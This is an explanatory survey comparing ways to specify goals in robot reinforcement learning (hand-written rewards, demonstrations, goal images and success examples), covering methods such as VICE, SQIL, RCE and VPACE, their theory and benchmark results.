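# Success Examples Compared with Hand-Written Rewards, Demonstrations and Goal Images in Robot Learning

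## Four ways to tell a robot what to achieve

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Roboticists use it for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as draping a cloth over a box or fitting a book into a gap on a shelf. Somebody still has to state what the robot should achieve. A person can write a reward, which is code that computes the score; record a full demonstration of the task; give the robot a goal image to reproduce; or supply success examples, which are single states or pictures of the finished task with no record of how it was reached. Learning from success examples alone is called example-based control, a term used in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021).

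Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and three families of tasks recur. Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 50 table-top tasks for a simulated Sawyer, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. Adroit is a simulated human-like hand with 24 joints that must open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen or move an object. In the Panda tasks, a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm has two blocks to lift, stack or insert into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare.

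Opening a drawer will be the example from here on because it is a Meta-World task that researchers have also taught to a real Panda arm.

### Learning by trial and error

At any moment the arm and the drawer are in some state. In Meta-World the robot receives that state as 39 numbers that give the gripper's position, how far its fingers are open, the position and orientation of up to two objects, the same readings from the moment before, and the position of the goal. It then takes an action, which consists of three numbers to move the gripper and one for the fingers. An environment step is one action and the observation that follows, and it is the usual unit for how much experience a method needs. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a time limit. The policy is the rule that picks actions, in practice a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions.

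After each step the robot gets a reward, a single number. Learning aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that arrives after 150 steps adds about 0.22 to the return, so a policy that opens the drawer sooner scores higher.

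Most methods in this field also learn a value function, which estimates the return the robot can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. The Q-function is a version that also takes the next action into account. An action's value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose only an open drawer earns a reward. Once the robot has opened it, the state just before gains value, then the state before that, until after many updates the state with the drawer closed gains value too. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q-values. Errors spread backwards in the same way, so an estimate that is too high at one state inflates the estimates for every state that leads there.

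Robot experience is hard to collect, so many methods store each step in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, including steps that older versions of the policy took. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a 2018 method called VICE to use a replay buffer. The original VICE could learn only from fresh experience and needed millions of steps. With the new version, a robot arm learned from camera images in one to four hours. They had also added occasional questions to a person, so the improvement did not come from replay alone.

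Training depends heavily on chance because the network starts from random weights and the robot tries random variations on its actions. The random seed is the number that sets these choices, and changing it can turn a success into a failure. Singh and colleagues gave one learner a reward for true success on a simulated door-opening task, and it failed with four of five seeds. A single run is therefore weak evidence. Eysenbach and colleagues averaged results over five seeds. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the Meta-World software in *Meta-World+*, used ten and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that one lucky or broken run has little effect.

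### What the person supplies

The shortest instruction is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the drawer is open past some mark and 0 otherwise. It specifies the goal exactly without favouring any particular way of reaching it. But it doesn't guide the robot towards the goal, so a robot that never opens the drawer by accident receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. The code takes a few lines, provided that something measures how far the drawer is open.

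A dense reward adds reward for partial progress. For the drawer, it might reward moving the gripper nearer to the handle, then gripping it, then each centimetre of travel. The robot gets useful feedback from its first steps, but the programmer has to work out the route in advance and may get it wrong. McLean and colleagues describe two sets of dense rewards for Meta-World. The designers based the first on a single pick-and-place routine (move above the object, descend, close the fingers, lift, carry, lower), which they trimmed to suit other tasks. On some tasks, maximising these rewards never produced a policy with a high success rate. For the second set, they wrote mostly separate functions for the 50 tasks and kept adding terms until a standard learning algorithm did well. It reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks within 20 million steps. So when a later paper compares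 a method with "the dense reward" in Meta-World, specialists have already debugged that reward against a learning algorithm. Someone with a new task and one real robot doesn't have such a reward to start from.

A full demonstration is a recording of the drawer going from closed to open, with the state at each moment and usually the action too. The person moves the arm by hand or steers it remotely. The recording provides far more information than a reward does, including the end state, the route, and often the exact motor commands. In 2017 Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues reported in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* that a small number of human demonstrations cut the experience a simulated Adroit hand needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. However, a recording doesn't mark which parts matter, so it includes any hesitation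 or unnecessary detour by the operator along with the pull. Demonstrations also demand more of the person than the other three methods. The operator needs a way to drive the arm and must be able to do the task through the robot's body, which Singh and colleagues call non-intuitive for most people.

A goal image takes a person much less work, since they can open the drawer, photograph it and close it again. The picture shows one acceptable result and leaves the robot to work out how to reach it. Its weakness is that it doesn't indicate which details matter. It might show the drawer open by 20 centimetres, the gripper on the left and a cup on the table, with nothing to mark the open drawer as the goal. Singh and colleagues give the example of a bookshelf with several empty slots. A goal image shows the book in one slot, so a robot that must match the image should carry the book there even when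 another slot is closer. They did not test this argument, as their experiment didn't include goal images.

A set of success examples shows many acceptable end states. For the Meta-World drawer, Eysenbach and colleagues had the simulator place the drawer at random open positions with the gripper touching the handle, and gave the learner 200 such states. The opening distance varies across the set, which is evidence that any of those distances is good enough. But the gripper is on the handle in every example, so the data can't show whether touching the handle is part of the task or a habit of whoever made the examples. Eysenbach and colleagues note that with only one example, the problem becomes the goal-image problem.

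Success examples also share the main weakness of a sparse reward, because they don't show the robot how to reach the goal. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, illustrate this with a loaded dishwasher, which reveals nothing about the long series of movements that loaded it. The robot still needs a number to learn from, and most methods obtain it by training a classifier to distinguish the examples from the robot's own states.

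Success examples are attractive because the person providing them needs little skill. Eysenbach (2021) points out in the Google Research post *Recursive Classification* that users can be quite bad at a task as long as they can identify the moments when it happened to be done. They can also use methods unavailable to the robot, such as opening a drawer with two hands when the robot has only one arm.

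### When the robot has only a camera

In simulation, a program can read the drawer's position directly from a variable. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) calls Meta-World's dense rewards unrealistic for real robots for this reason, and instead trains on the simulator's success signal as a sparse reward. This removes the reward shaping but still depends on the simulator, because the success signal is computed from the same hidden variables.

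On a real robot with a camera, the input might be a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels, the size Singh and colleagues used. That is about 21,000 numbers, and none of them is the distance the drawer has moved. To give even a sparse reward, a program must find the drawer in the picture and estimate how far it is open, even when the light changes or the arm is partly in the way. The programmer must therefore build a vision system that detects success before the robot can start learning, although the appeal of learning from pictures was to avoid building one. The alternative is to add sensors, in a different arrangement for each task. Singh and colleagues report that earlier researchers used thermal cameras to follow poured liquid, motion-capture systems to track objects, and accelerometers to sense the state of a door. Some goals cannot be measured at all, and Eysenbach's examples are whether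 a room is clean and whether a door is sufficiently shut.

One shortcut is to reward what the robot can measure about itself. Singh and colleagues did this when teaching an arm to drape a cloth over a box, rewarding it for bringing its gripper close to a target position. The gripper went straight to the target, but the cloth did not drape. The learner in that trial also had no camera input, so the failure could have come from the poor reward, the missing images, or both.

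Success examples remove the need for the detection program when the method learns from pictures, because a photograph of the open drawer comes in the same form as the robot's observations. Ablett and colleagues taught a real Panda arm to open a drawer from success examples, without a reward, but they kept some of the instrumentation because the robot located the drawer using printed markers tracked by a camera.

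### What a fair comparison reports

A comparison of methods needs at least five measures: the amount of supervision each method got, the number of environment steps it used, the hours the robot ran, the minutes people spent, and the performance of the final policy. Two methods can look equal on one measure and differ several-fold on another.

Counting only the success examples for the main task can understate how much supervision a robot received. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success examples for each real task, and a person then answered between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions during training. Ablett and colleagues used 50 examples per task on the real drawer, but their robot also practised reaching and grasping as auxiliary tasks, each with its own examples. The total is 150 if all three tasks had the same number.

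The same number of training steps can take very different amounts of time on different robots. The cloth-draping robot took 25,000 steps in about four hours. The Panda arm learned to open its drawer in about 100 minutes, which is also about 25,000 steps at the stated pace of 1,000 steps every four minutes. Human time is the figure that papers most often leave out or define narrowly. Ablett and colleagues collected all their real-world examples in under a minute, but that time excludes other human work, such as setting up the markers.

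The last quantity, how well the policy does, can mean either success rate or return, which readers often conflate. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task, and the return is the total reward. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and a dense reward gives up to 10 per step over a 500-step episode. One robot grips the handle but never pulls, receiving 5 at every step, for an undiscounted return of 2,500. Another fumbles for 300 steps, receiving 1 at each, then opens the drawer and receives 10 at each of the remaining 200, for a lower return of 2,300.

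Returns also depend on the reward function used to compute them. On Meta-World's pick-and-place task, the older dense reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the newer one at 10, and McLean and colleagues found that researchers had been comparing results across the two versions as if they were the same benchmark. For the drawer task, Eysenbach and colleagues instead measured how far the robot had pulled the drawer. An average of 10 centimetres could mean 10 every time, or 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. If success requires 15 centimetres, the success rates are 0% and 50%. When Ablett and colleagues reused those Sawyer tasks and the Adroit ones in 2024, they could report only returns, because those versions did not check for success. *OGPO* (2026) still scores Adroit by normalised return.

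Success rates also depend on the threshold for success, when it is checked, and the number of trials. For Meta-World, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) gives a threshold of 5 centimetres between an object and its goal. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as successful only if the condition holds at the final step, so a robot that opens the drawer and then knocks it shut fails, though it would pass under a rule that accepts success at any moment. Singh and colleagues tested each real-robot policy in ten trials, and a policy that works 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding in all ten.

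Neither number measures how the robot performed the task. On the original Adroit tasks, Ablett and colleagues saw policies get high returns by throwing the hammer at the nail and by hitting the door handle without grasping it. These moves exploited flaws in the simulator, and the researchers expected that they would almost certainly damage real equipment.

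## What theory says examples can and cannot specify

Each method uses its own rule to turn a success example into a number that a robot can learn from. Writing these rules in one notation shows which facts about the task the examples supply and which the method must assume. Let s be the robot's current state and a its action, s′ and a′ the state and action one step later, and s* a success example. The policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and p(success | s) is the probability that state s counts as a finished task.

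### From examples to a learning signal

The simplest method trains a success classifier once, on the examples and a set of failures, and then freezes it. The reward is

r(s) = log p(success | s)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this reward works as a penalty that shrinks as the probability rises. The penalty is about 0.1 for a state that the classifier rates at 0.9, 0.7 for one at 0.5, and 4.6 for one at 0.01. Singh and colleagues point out that the log-probability often climbs smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which provides some of the guidance of a dense reward. But a neural network's output can also jump abruptly from one label to the other, which makes the reward nearly sparse. To smooth the jump, they trained the classifier on blended images, such as 70% of one picture and 30% of another, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

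The frozen classifier is only as good as its failures, since a policy can drift into states unlike any of them that the classifier scores wrongly. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, took the failures from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, runs the current policy, trains the classifier to separate the states it reached from the success examples, improves the policy against the new classifier, and repeats. The classifier has a fixed form,

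D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is a neural network, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the first expression into the second leaves f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term pays the policy for keeping its actions varied. The first, once the loop has settled, equals log p(success | s, a), so VICE aims at the same quantity as the frozen classifier but with failures that keep pace with the policy. The original version needed an action to go with each success example, which a photograph doesn't have. Singh and colleagues filled the gap by drawing the action from the current policy, and they took the failures from the replay buffer.

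SQIL, short for soft Q imitation learning, has no classifier at all. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, stored every step of the supplied data with a reward of 1 and every step the robot took with a reward of 0, and they drew half of each training batch from each source. The Q-function then moves towards these targets, where V is the value of a state:

supplied data: 1 + γV(s*)
the robot's own steps: 0 + γV(s′)

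Reddy and colleagues designed SQIL for full demonstrations, in which every state has a recorded action and a successor. To use it with success examples, Ablett and colleagues assume that a finished task stays finished, so each example leads to itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of an example can then climb to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. SQIL also mislabels some successes, because it gives the robot's own data a reward of 0 even when the robot opens a drawer by itself. As the robot improves, these zeros pull down the effective reward for success. Reddy and colleagues show that sampling demonstrations and robot data in equal amounts keeps this reward from falling below 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the robot's data. At their default of λ = 1, this minimum is one half.

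The fourth rule belongs to RCE, or recursive classification of examples, the method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed. Its classifier C(s, a) predicts whether the robot will succeed later on, where the others score the state in front of them. Positive and negative examples carry weights that make the ratio C/(1 − C), for a perfect classifier, equal the probability of future success. A success example gets the label 1 with weight 1 − γ. A step the robot took gets a label computed from the classifier's own output one step later:

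w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))
y = γw / (1 + γw)

If γ = 0.99 and C = 0.4 at the next step, then w = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667, γw ≈ 0.66, and y ≈ 0.66/1.66 ≈ 0.398. A classifier that learns to output y for the current step has a ratio C/(1 − C) of 0.66 there, which is 99% of the ratio one step later. The estimate therefore shrinks by 1% with each step further from success, just as a discounted reward does. The ratio is supposed to be a probability, so C should never exceed 0.5, though Eysenbach and colleagues saw no difference when they forced the network to respect that limit.

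### What a pile of successes leaves out

All four rules need some version of p(success | s), and success examples alone don't determine it. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

The examples supply the first factor, the share of successes that took place in state s. They don't supply the overall success rate p(success) or p(s), which is how often the person ended up in that state, failures included.

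Suppose a person puts cups away on two shelves and keeps a photograph each time the cup ends up standing firmly, which the camera can't see. After 100 successes, 80 photographs show the high shelf and 20 show the low one. Two different histories could lie behind them:

| | Attempts, high shelf | Attempts, low shelf | Success rate, high | Success rate, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 160 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
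| Second history | 80 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The robot should use the low shelf in the first history and the high shelf in the second, but the photographs are the same in both. A million more photographs in the same proportions would not show which shelf to use, because the failures would still be missing.

In many tasks, such as opening a drawer, a state either is a success or isn't, so every state in the example set has a success probability of 1. Even then, the learning rules depend on how often each state appears among the examples, so a person who happens to photograph the high shelf more often also raises its reward.

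Any method therefore has to assume something about p(s), and Eysenbach and colleagues offer two options. The first is that the person visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's own data, which amounts to assuming that the person and the robot have the same abilities. Earlier methods, including VICE, relied on this assumption without stating it. It can give badly wrong results. If the robot's arm reaches the low shelf easily, its data might contain 90 low placements for every 10 high ones. The ratio p(s | success)/p(s) is then 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for the low one. Whichever history is true, the high shelf looks 36 times better, mostly because it is hard for the robot to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues report that RCE still succeeded in experiments that violated the assumption.

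Their second option assumes the worst. An imaginary opponent picks whatever p(s) makes the robot's policy look least successful, and the robot looks for the policy that does best against that opponent. The opponent's best reply has an exact solution, and it leaves the policy with the score

p(success) · (Σ √(pπ(s) · p(s | success)))²

where the sum runs over all states and pπ(s) is the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that the policy spends in s. Leave out travel and the factor p(success), which is the same for every policy. A robot that always uses the high shelf then scores 0.8, one that always uses the low shelf scores 0.2, and one that splits its time 80 to 20 scores 1. The best policy copies the proportions in the examples. Formally, it minimises the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they match.

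Such a policy keeps working if some examples are mislabelled, because it doesn't rely entirely on one of them. But it loses some of the freedom that made examples attractive. On the bookshelf with several empty slots, the worst-case version pushes the robot to spread its visits over all the slots in the examples instead of using the nearest one.

In practice, RCE lies somewhere between the two. When the robot keeps visiting one success state, that state fills the replay buffer, so its p(s) rises and the classifier's output for it drops. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a flat two-dimensional world with two clusters of success states. Trained on a fixed, evenly spread data set, the policy went straight to the nearer cluster. When they kept collecting data with the latest policy, it visited both. Their theoretical result, which they call quite weak, is that the worst-case solution is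 a fixed point of this process. They did not prove that training reaches that solution, and the proof requires a policy that can spend every step in a success state.

### Once, or all the time?

A photograph of an open drawer doesn't show whether the drawer should be open at some moment, at the end, or for as long as possible. Fu and colleagues let the user specify this separately. In their ALL version, the event should happen at every step; in AT, at one given step; and in ANY, at least once. The choice greatly affects the probability of success. If each of ten steps independently has a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.65, while the chance of success at all ten is one in ten billion.

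They tested the choice with hand-set probabilities, so that errors in a learned classifier could not affect the results. On a simulated two-legged runner and an arm that throws a block at a target, ALL and ANY gave almost the same average distance to the goal. The minimum distance was smaller under ANY, at 0.97 against 2.01 for the runner and 0.25 against 0.36 for the block. These are averages of five trials, and the runner's minimum distance varied by nearly 0.5 between trials.

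RCE's objective rewards staying successful as well as getting there, because its "probability of future success" refers to one future moment drawn at random, with nearer moments more likely. With γ = 0.99, a robot that opens the drawer after 100 steps and leaves it open scores about 0.37, while one that opens it after 50 steps and lets it slide shut one step later scores 0.006. The person probably wants the drawer to stay open, but staying successful isn't the goal in a task such as ringing a bell.

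### The equivalence with a sparse reward

Eysenbach and colleagues proved what RCE computes in a small discrete world, one with so few states that a program can keep a separate entry for every state and action. Under their first assumption, a perfect classifier satisfies

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[w]

where E[w] is the average of w over what may happen next. The proof counts labels. For a given state and action, the examples contribute the label 1 with weight (1 − γ) · p(success | s), the next step contributes the label 1 with weight γw, and the ordinary negative label 0 has weight 1. The classifier settles at the weighted average, and dividing the weight on 1 by the weight on 0 gives the right-hand side.

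This has the same form as the update for a Q-function, with the ratio C/(1 − C) in place of the Q-value and (1 − γ) · p(success | s) in place of the reward. So on average, and without being given the reward, RCE does the same thing as value iteration, which recomputes every value from the reward and the next value until the values stop changing. It converges for the same reason. This argument assumes a fixed policy, and a separate lemma shows that switching to the actions with the highest C never makes the policy worse.

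For the drawer, with γ = 0.99, the examples imply a sparse reward of 0.01 when the drawer is open and 0 when it is closed. Unlike a sparse reward, examples also show the learner the end state before the robot has reached it. This doesn't help if the values are stored as separate entries in a table. The value of the open drawer can then reach the closed drawer only through a recorded step that connects them, and a robot that has never opened the drawer has no such step. The proof also assumes that the robot's data contain the success states, because the formula divides by how often they occur.

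This result holds less strictly for neural networks, since a classifier that has learned what an open drawer looks like may also give a half-open one a raised score. In 2018, VICE finished closer to the goal than a learner with the true sparse reward on two of three simulated tasks. Fu and colleagues attributed this to such a shaping effect, though the theory does not guarantee it. *MURAL* (2021) addresses the shortcomings of standard success classifiers by training them with conditional normalised maximum likelihood, which leaves the classifier uncertain about states unlike those it has seen, and reports better exploration as a result.

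### A corridor of n cells

With a sparse reward, a robot exploring at random can take a long time to reach its goal. In a corridor of n cells, for example, the robot starts in cell 1, the goal is cell n, and each step is left or right with equal chance. If the robot moves left from cell 1, it stays put, so reaching cell 2 takes 2 steps on average. From any later cell k, half the moves go left and the robot has to return to the cell it left, so reaching the next cell for the first time takes 2k steps on average. The total is n(n − 1) steps, or roughly n². A corridor of 10 cells takes 90 steps on average, and one of 100 cells takes 9,900.

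A robot with a photograph of cell n must take those 9,900 steps before it learns anything about the route. Once it arrives, the replay buffer holds the whole path, so repeated updates can carry the value back to cell 1 without new experience.

With a dense reward for each cell gained, the robot tries left in each new cell, learns from the reward that it has lost ground, steps back and goes right. That takes about three steps per cell, or 300 for the whole corridor. A full demonstration with actions shows 99 moves to the right, and a robot that copies them needs no trial and error. Copying looks better in the corridor than it would elsewhere, because the robot can't leave the demonstrated path. Reddy and colleagues describe how, in other settings, small errors take the copying robot into states that the demonstration never covered, where it doesn't know how to get back.

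Many tasks are harder than this corridor. If every wrong move sent the robot back to cell 1, as dropping a block can undo all earlier progress, a corridor of only 21 cells would take about two million steps on average. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that purely random exploration is known to need exponentially many steps in this way. But a robot that seeks out rarely visited cells, given only the photograph, crosses the original corridor about as fast as one with a dense reward. So the advantage of a dense reward depends on how well the learner would have explored without it.

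### How much a dense reward saves

Gupta and colleagues set out to prove how much a hint about the value of each state can help a learning algorithm. They started with UCBVI, which explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and gave it a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the best return available from each state. The guess can be wrong, as long as there is some factor β for which the true best value V*(s) is at most β · Ṽ(s) in every state. Their version scales the exploration bonus by the guess, so that it explores unpromising states less, and caps the learned value of each state at β · Ṽ(s).

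The cap lets the algorithm skip some states. Suppose the best return from the current state is 0.50, and turning right leads to a state with a guess of 0.30. With β = 1.5, the cap there is 0.45, so turning right can't be best, and the algorithm stops trying it after a limited number of attempts. It then also skips every state that the robot can reach only by turning right.

The theorem measures regret, which is the gap between the best policy's return and the learner's, added up over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms, the main part of the bound is

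H · β · Ṽmax · √(|S_remain| · |A| · T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax the largest guess, |A| the number of actions, and |S_remain| the number of states that the hint could not rule out. The rest grows only with the logarithm of T. Without the hint, the bound has H² in front and counts every state. If the hint rules out half the states, the episodes needed to reach a given average regret fall by half. If an episode lasts 150 steps but can earn at most 1 in total, and β = 1.5, the factor in front falls from 22,500 to 225.

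Simulations in small mazes agree with the theory. In a double corridor, with the start in the middle and the goal at the left end, the hint greatly reduced exploration by letting the learner skip the whole right-hand side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way anyway. Most of the benefit came from the cap, and scaling the bonus alone did less. Guesses with β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, while a very large β hurt, especially in mazes with only a few paths to the goal. But Gupta and colleagues made the guesses by randomly distorting the true best values, which someone writing a reward for a new task wouldn't have.

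The theorem doesn't mention success examples, but in a small discrete world they amount to a sparse reward, so its case without the hint applies to them. The theorem may understate their disadvantage there, since most practical robot learners explore by random variation and have no exploration bonus. A classifier whose score rises smoothly could supply its own hint, but only if it meets the condition on β. If it gives the first cell of the corridor a score of one in a million when the true value is 0.4, β has to be 400,000, which makes the caps too loose to rule anything out.

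### Why the theorems stop short of real robots

All of these proofs assume a table that stores a separate estimate for each state. Even if each of the 39 numbers in a Meta-World state could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁹ states, and a robot could visit only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network handles this by generalising, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. This generalisation, which a table lacks, can let a classifier give guidance near the goal, but it can also make the classifier assign high scores to states unrelated to success.

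The proofs also assume conditions that training doesn't meet. The result for RCE assumes average updates, a perfect classifier and a fixed dataset, but in practice the robot's data change with every new policy. The working version makes changes that the theorem doesn't cover, such as mixing targets from one step and ten steps ahead. On the task of moving an object between bins, Eysenbach and colleagues found the classifier's outputs too low, so they trained two classifiers and used the higher output, whereas standard practice is to use the lower. They also report that the outputs are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well, so a ratio of 0.66 can't be read as a 66% probability. The theorem from Gupta and colleagues assumes that the algorithm knows the reward function and that each state belongs to one fixed time in the episode. Its bound covers only the worst case, so a method with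 a better bound can still learn more slowly.

Convergence is the most serious loss. Training a neural network from a replay buffer, towards targets that the network itself produces, can make value estimates grow without limit, even when the same procedure in a table would settle. Ablett and colleagues saw a form of this with SQIL's labels. An ordinary state should never be worth more than a finished task, yet when several policies fed the buffer, the estimates for ordinary states rose far above what was possible. Their method, VPACE, adds a penalty to the training loss,

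λ · [max(Q − Qmax, 0)² + max(Qmin − Q, 0)²]

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty, Qmax is the average value of the success examples and Qmin is the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The table version has no need of such a term, because its values end up inside those limits anyway.

Theory has also been a poor guide to which method performs best. RCE has a convergence proof for success examples, whereas Reddy and colleagues justified SQIL by relating it to a form of imitation that needs recorded actions. In 2021 Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE performed much better than SQIL, though only RCE used ten-step targets. In 2024 Ablett and colleagues tested both on a wider set of tasks that included the earlier ones, found SQIL significantly better, and built VPACE on it.

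## Simulated benchmarks where every method gets the same examples

The opposite rankings of SQIL and RCE come from two simulated benchmarks, one from 2021 and one from 2024. In each, the researchers gave several learning methods the same success examples for each task and trained them in the simulator without a reward. Differences between the final policies should come from the methods if the researchers built and tuned each one equally well, but in the 2021 benchmark they didn't.

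### Seven tasks and 200 examples each

Eysenbach and colleagues gave every method 200 success examples for each of five Meta-World tasks for the Sawyer arm and two tasks for the Adroit hand. For the arm, a script put the object in a finished position inside the simulator and moved the gripper onto it. For the hand, they drew examples at random from the last 50 observations of each recorded human demonstration.

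| Task | What a success example shows | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Drawer at a random open position, gripper touching the handle | Distance the drawer moved |
| Push | Puck at a random spot in a small target area, gripper touching it | Distance the puck moved towards the goal |
| Lift | Puck at a random height, inside the gripper | Height of the puck at the last step |
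| Close box | Lid on the box, its handle inside the gripper | Horizontal distance the lid moved towards the centre of the box |
| Bin picking | Object at a random spot in the target bin, inside the gripper | Horizontal distance the object moved towards the centre of that bin |
| Door and hammer (Adroit) | A late moment in a human demonstration | The task's default reward |

Eysenbach and colleagues used the scores in the right-hand column only to grade the finished policies, and they didn't train any learner on a hand-written reward for comparison. So the benchmark ranks ways of using examples, but it can't show whether 200 examples are better or worse than a reward. The scores are also loose measures of success, because a policy that holds the lid just above the box would score as well as one that closes the box.

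The researchers compared RCE mainly with VICE, SQIL, DAC, ORIL and PURL. DAC is a relative of VICE that learns from a replay buffer. ORIL (2020) and PURL (2019) also learn a reward, but they treat the robot's own data as unlabelled because some of it may show successes. The researchers also ran some of these methods in a "frozen" form, which learns the reward once and then keeps it fixed. Every method ran with five seeds, in episodes of 151 steps for the arm and 200 for the hand.

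RCE outperformed the other methods on all seven tasks. SQIL was the next best, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and levelled off at a lower return. No method except RCE made any progress on bin picking or hammering. In the Google post from the same year, Eysenbach describes the hammer result more mildly, saying that RCE was more reliable than the earlier methods.

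The researchers checked their implementations of the competing methods by confirming that all of them could learn a very simple reaching task. This rules out an implementation that doesn't work at all, but a poorly configured one might pass such an easy test and still fail at hammering.

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a variety of tasks, including the hardest that at least one of the methods could learn. This rule treated the methods alike, since a task that only SQIL could learn would also have qualified. But it excluded every task on which all the methods failed, so the benchmark makes example-based control look more capable than it is. RCE also got its special adjustment for bin picking, the switch to the higher classifier output. The researchers report that this helped substantially, and they describe no matching change for the other methods.

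RCE was not sensitive to most of its settings. Its results were about the same for discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998, and worse only at 0.9 and 0.999. Changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference. Labelling starting states as negative, to give the classifier some definite failures, left results about the same on the hammer task and made them worse on the door task. But the number of steps the training targets looked ahead mattered a great deal. RCE did substantially worse on the push and drawer tasks without targets that look ten steps ahead, and the version of SQIL in this benchmark didn't use them.

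### Three tasks from camera images

In a separate set of experiments, the learner saw images instead of positions. Two of the three tasks only required the Sawyer arm to reach for an object, in episodes of 51 steps. The object's position changed between episodes in one task, and its size changed in the other. The size task tests whether the method learns a general notion of success, because the robot can't resize the object to reproduce any of the example images exactly and has to recognise that success means being at the object.

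The third task was to clear an object off the table. To make success examples, the researchers deleted the object from the simulated scene and moved the gripper to a random position. This is an extreme case of the benefit, described earlier, that a person can produce the finished state in ways the robot can't.

RCE learned both reaching tasks, including the one with objects of unfamiliar size. All the other methods made some progress on these tasks but learned more slowly, with SQIL the fastest among them. Only RCE made progress on clearing the table.

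RCE and every rival failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. The researchers suspect the cause is a general difficulty with learning value estimates from high-dimensional inputs, which also affects robots that learn from rewards. They had simplified the problem by giving every method an image encoder, the part of the network that condenses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, with random, untrained weights. In early tests, random weights worked at least as well as trained ones.

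Ablett and colleagues ran all their experiments for the 2024 benchmark on numerical states, so it didn't fill this gap. They assume that images would slow their method down but not stop it from working, as other researchers had found for other methods in some environments.

### Practising simpler tasks first

Ablett and colleagues thought that exploration was the main obstacle. As in the corridor in the previous section, a photograph of the finished task doesn't guide the robot until it gets near the end. Their method, VPACE, adds examples of simpler tasks that lead up to the full one.

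The tests covered 19 simulated tasks. Seven used the Panda arm: reaching, lifting a block, moving a block, stacking, unstacking and restacking, bringing a block to a fixed area, and inserting a block into a tight slot. Six used the Sawyer arm. The other six were the door, hammer and relocation tasks for the Adroit hand, each in two versions. The original version takes absolute positions as actions. The modified version takes small changes in position, which makes crude, violent movements harder. On the original relocation task, no method earned any return within 1.5 million environment steps.

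To teach VPACE to open a drawer, a person supplies 200 examples of the open drawer, 200 of the gripper at the handle (reach) and 200 of the gripper holding the handle (grasp). VPACE creates a separate policy and Q-function for each task. When Ablett and colleagues let the tasks share network weights, performance fell substantially.

The program divides each training episode into five periods. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm in each period, and for the Sawyer arm and the Adroit hand it picks one of two fixed sequences:

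- reach, grasp, main, main, main
- main in all five periods

In the reach-and-grasp sequence, the drawer-opening policy takes over when the gripper may already be on the handle. A small random pull can then move the drawer, so the robot experiences the last part of the task long before it would have got there by chance. The program stores every step in one replay buffer, and all three policies train on all of it, whichever policy was in control. After training, the researchers discard the scheduler and test only the drawer-opening policy.

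The Panda tasks use four auxiliary tasks (reach, grasp, lift and release) and eight periods per episode. Half the time, the scheduler follows one of three hand-written sequences, such as reach, lift, main, release, performed twice. Otherwise it draws a task at random for each period, with a probability of 0.5 for the main task and 0.125 for each auxiliary task. A random schedule would open with reach, lift, main in only one of every 128 episodes on average, so the hand-written sequences supply a useful order far more often. However, the same group found in an earlier project that such sequences added little to a random schedule.

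VPACE gets more information from the person than the other methods do. SQIL, DAC and RCE got the 200 examples of the main task, while VPACE got 600 for a Sawyer task and 1,000 for most Panda tasks. The Panda tasks could reuse much of the auxiliary data, however. The person also has to decide which simpler tasks lead to the main one, much as the designer of a dense reward does. Ablett and colleagues argue that this is easier than writing a dense reward because nobody has to weigh the stages against each other.

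The extra examples alone can't explain the results. On the unstack-and-restack task, VPACE with 10 examples per task (50 in total) still did far better than the competing methods did with 200.

### What the auxiliary tasks achieved

Ablett and colleagues compared VPACE with SQIL, DAC, RCE and a version of SQIL with an exploration bonus. The bonus comes from random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another that has fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the error can serve as a reward for reaching them.

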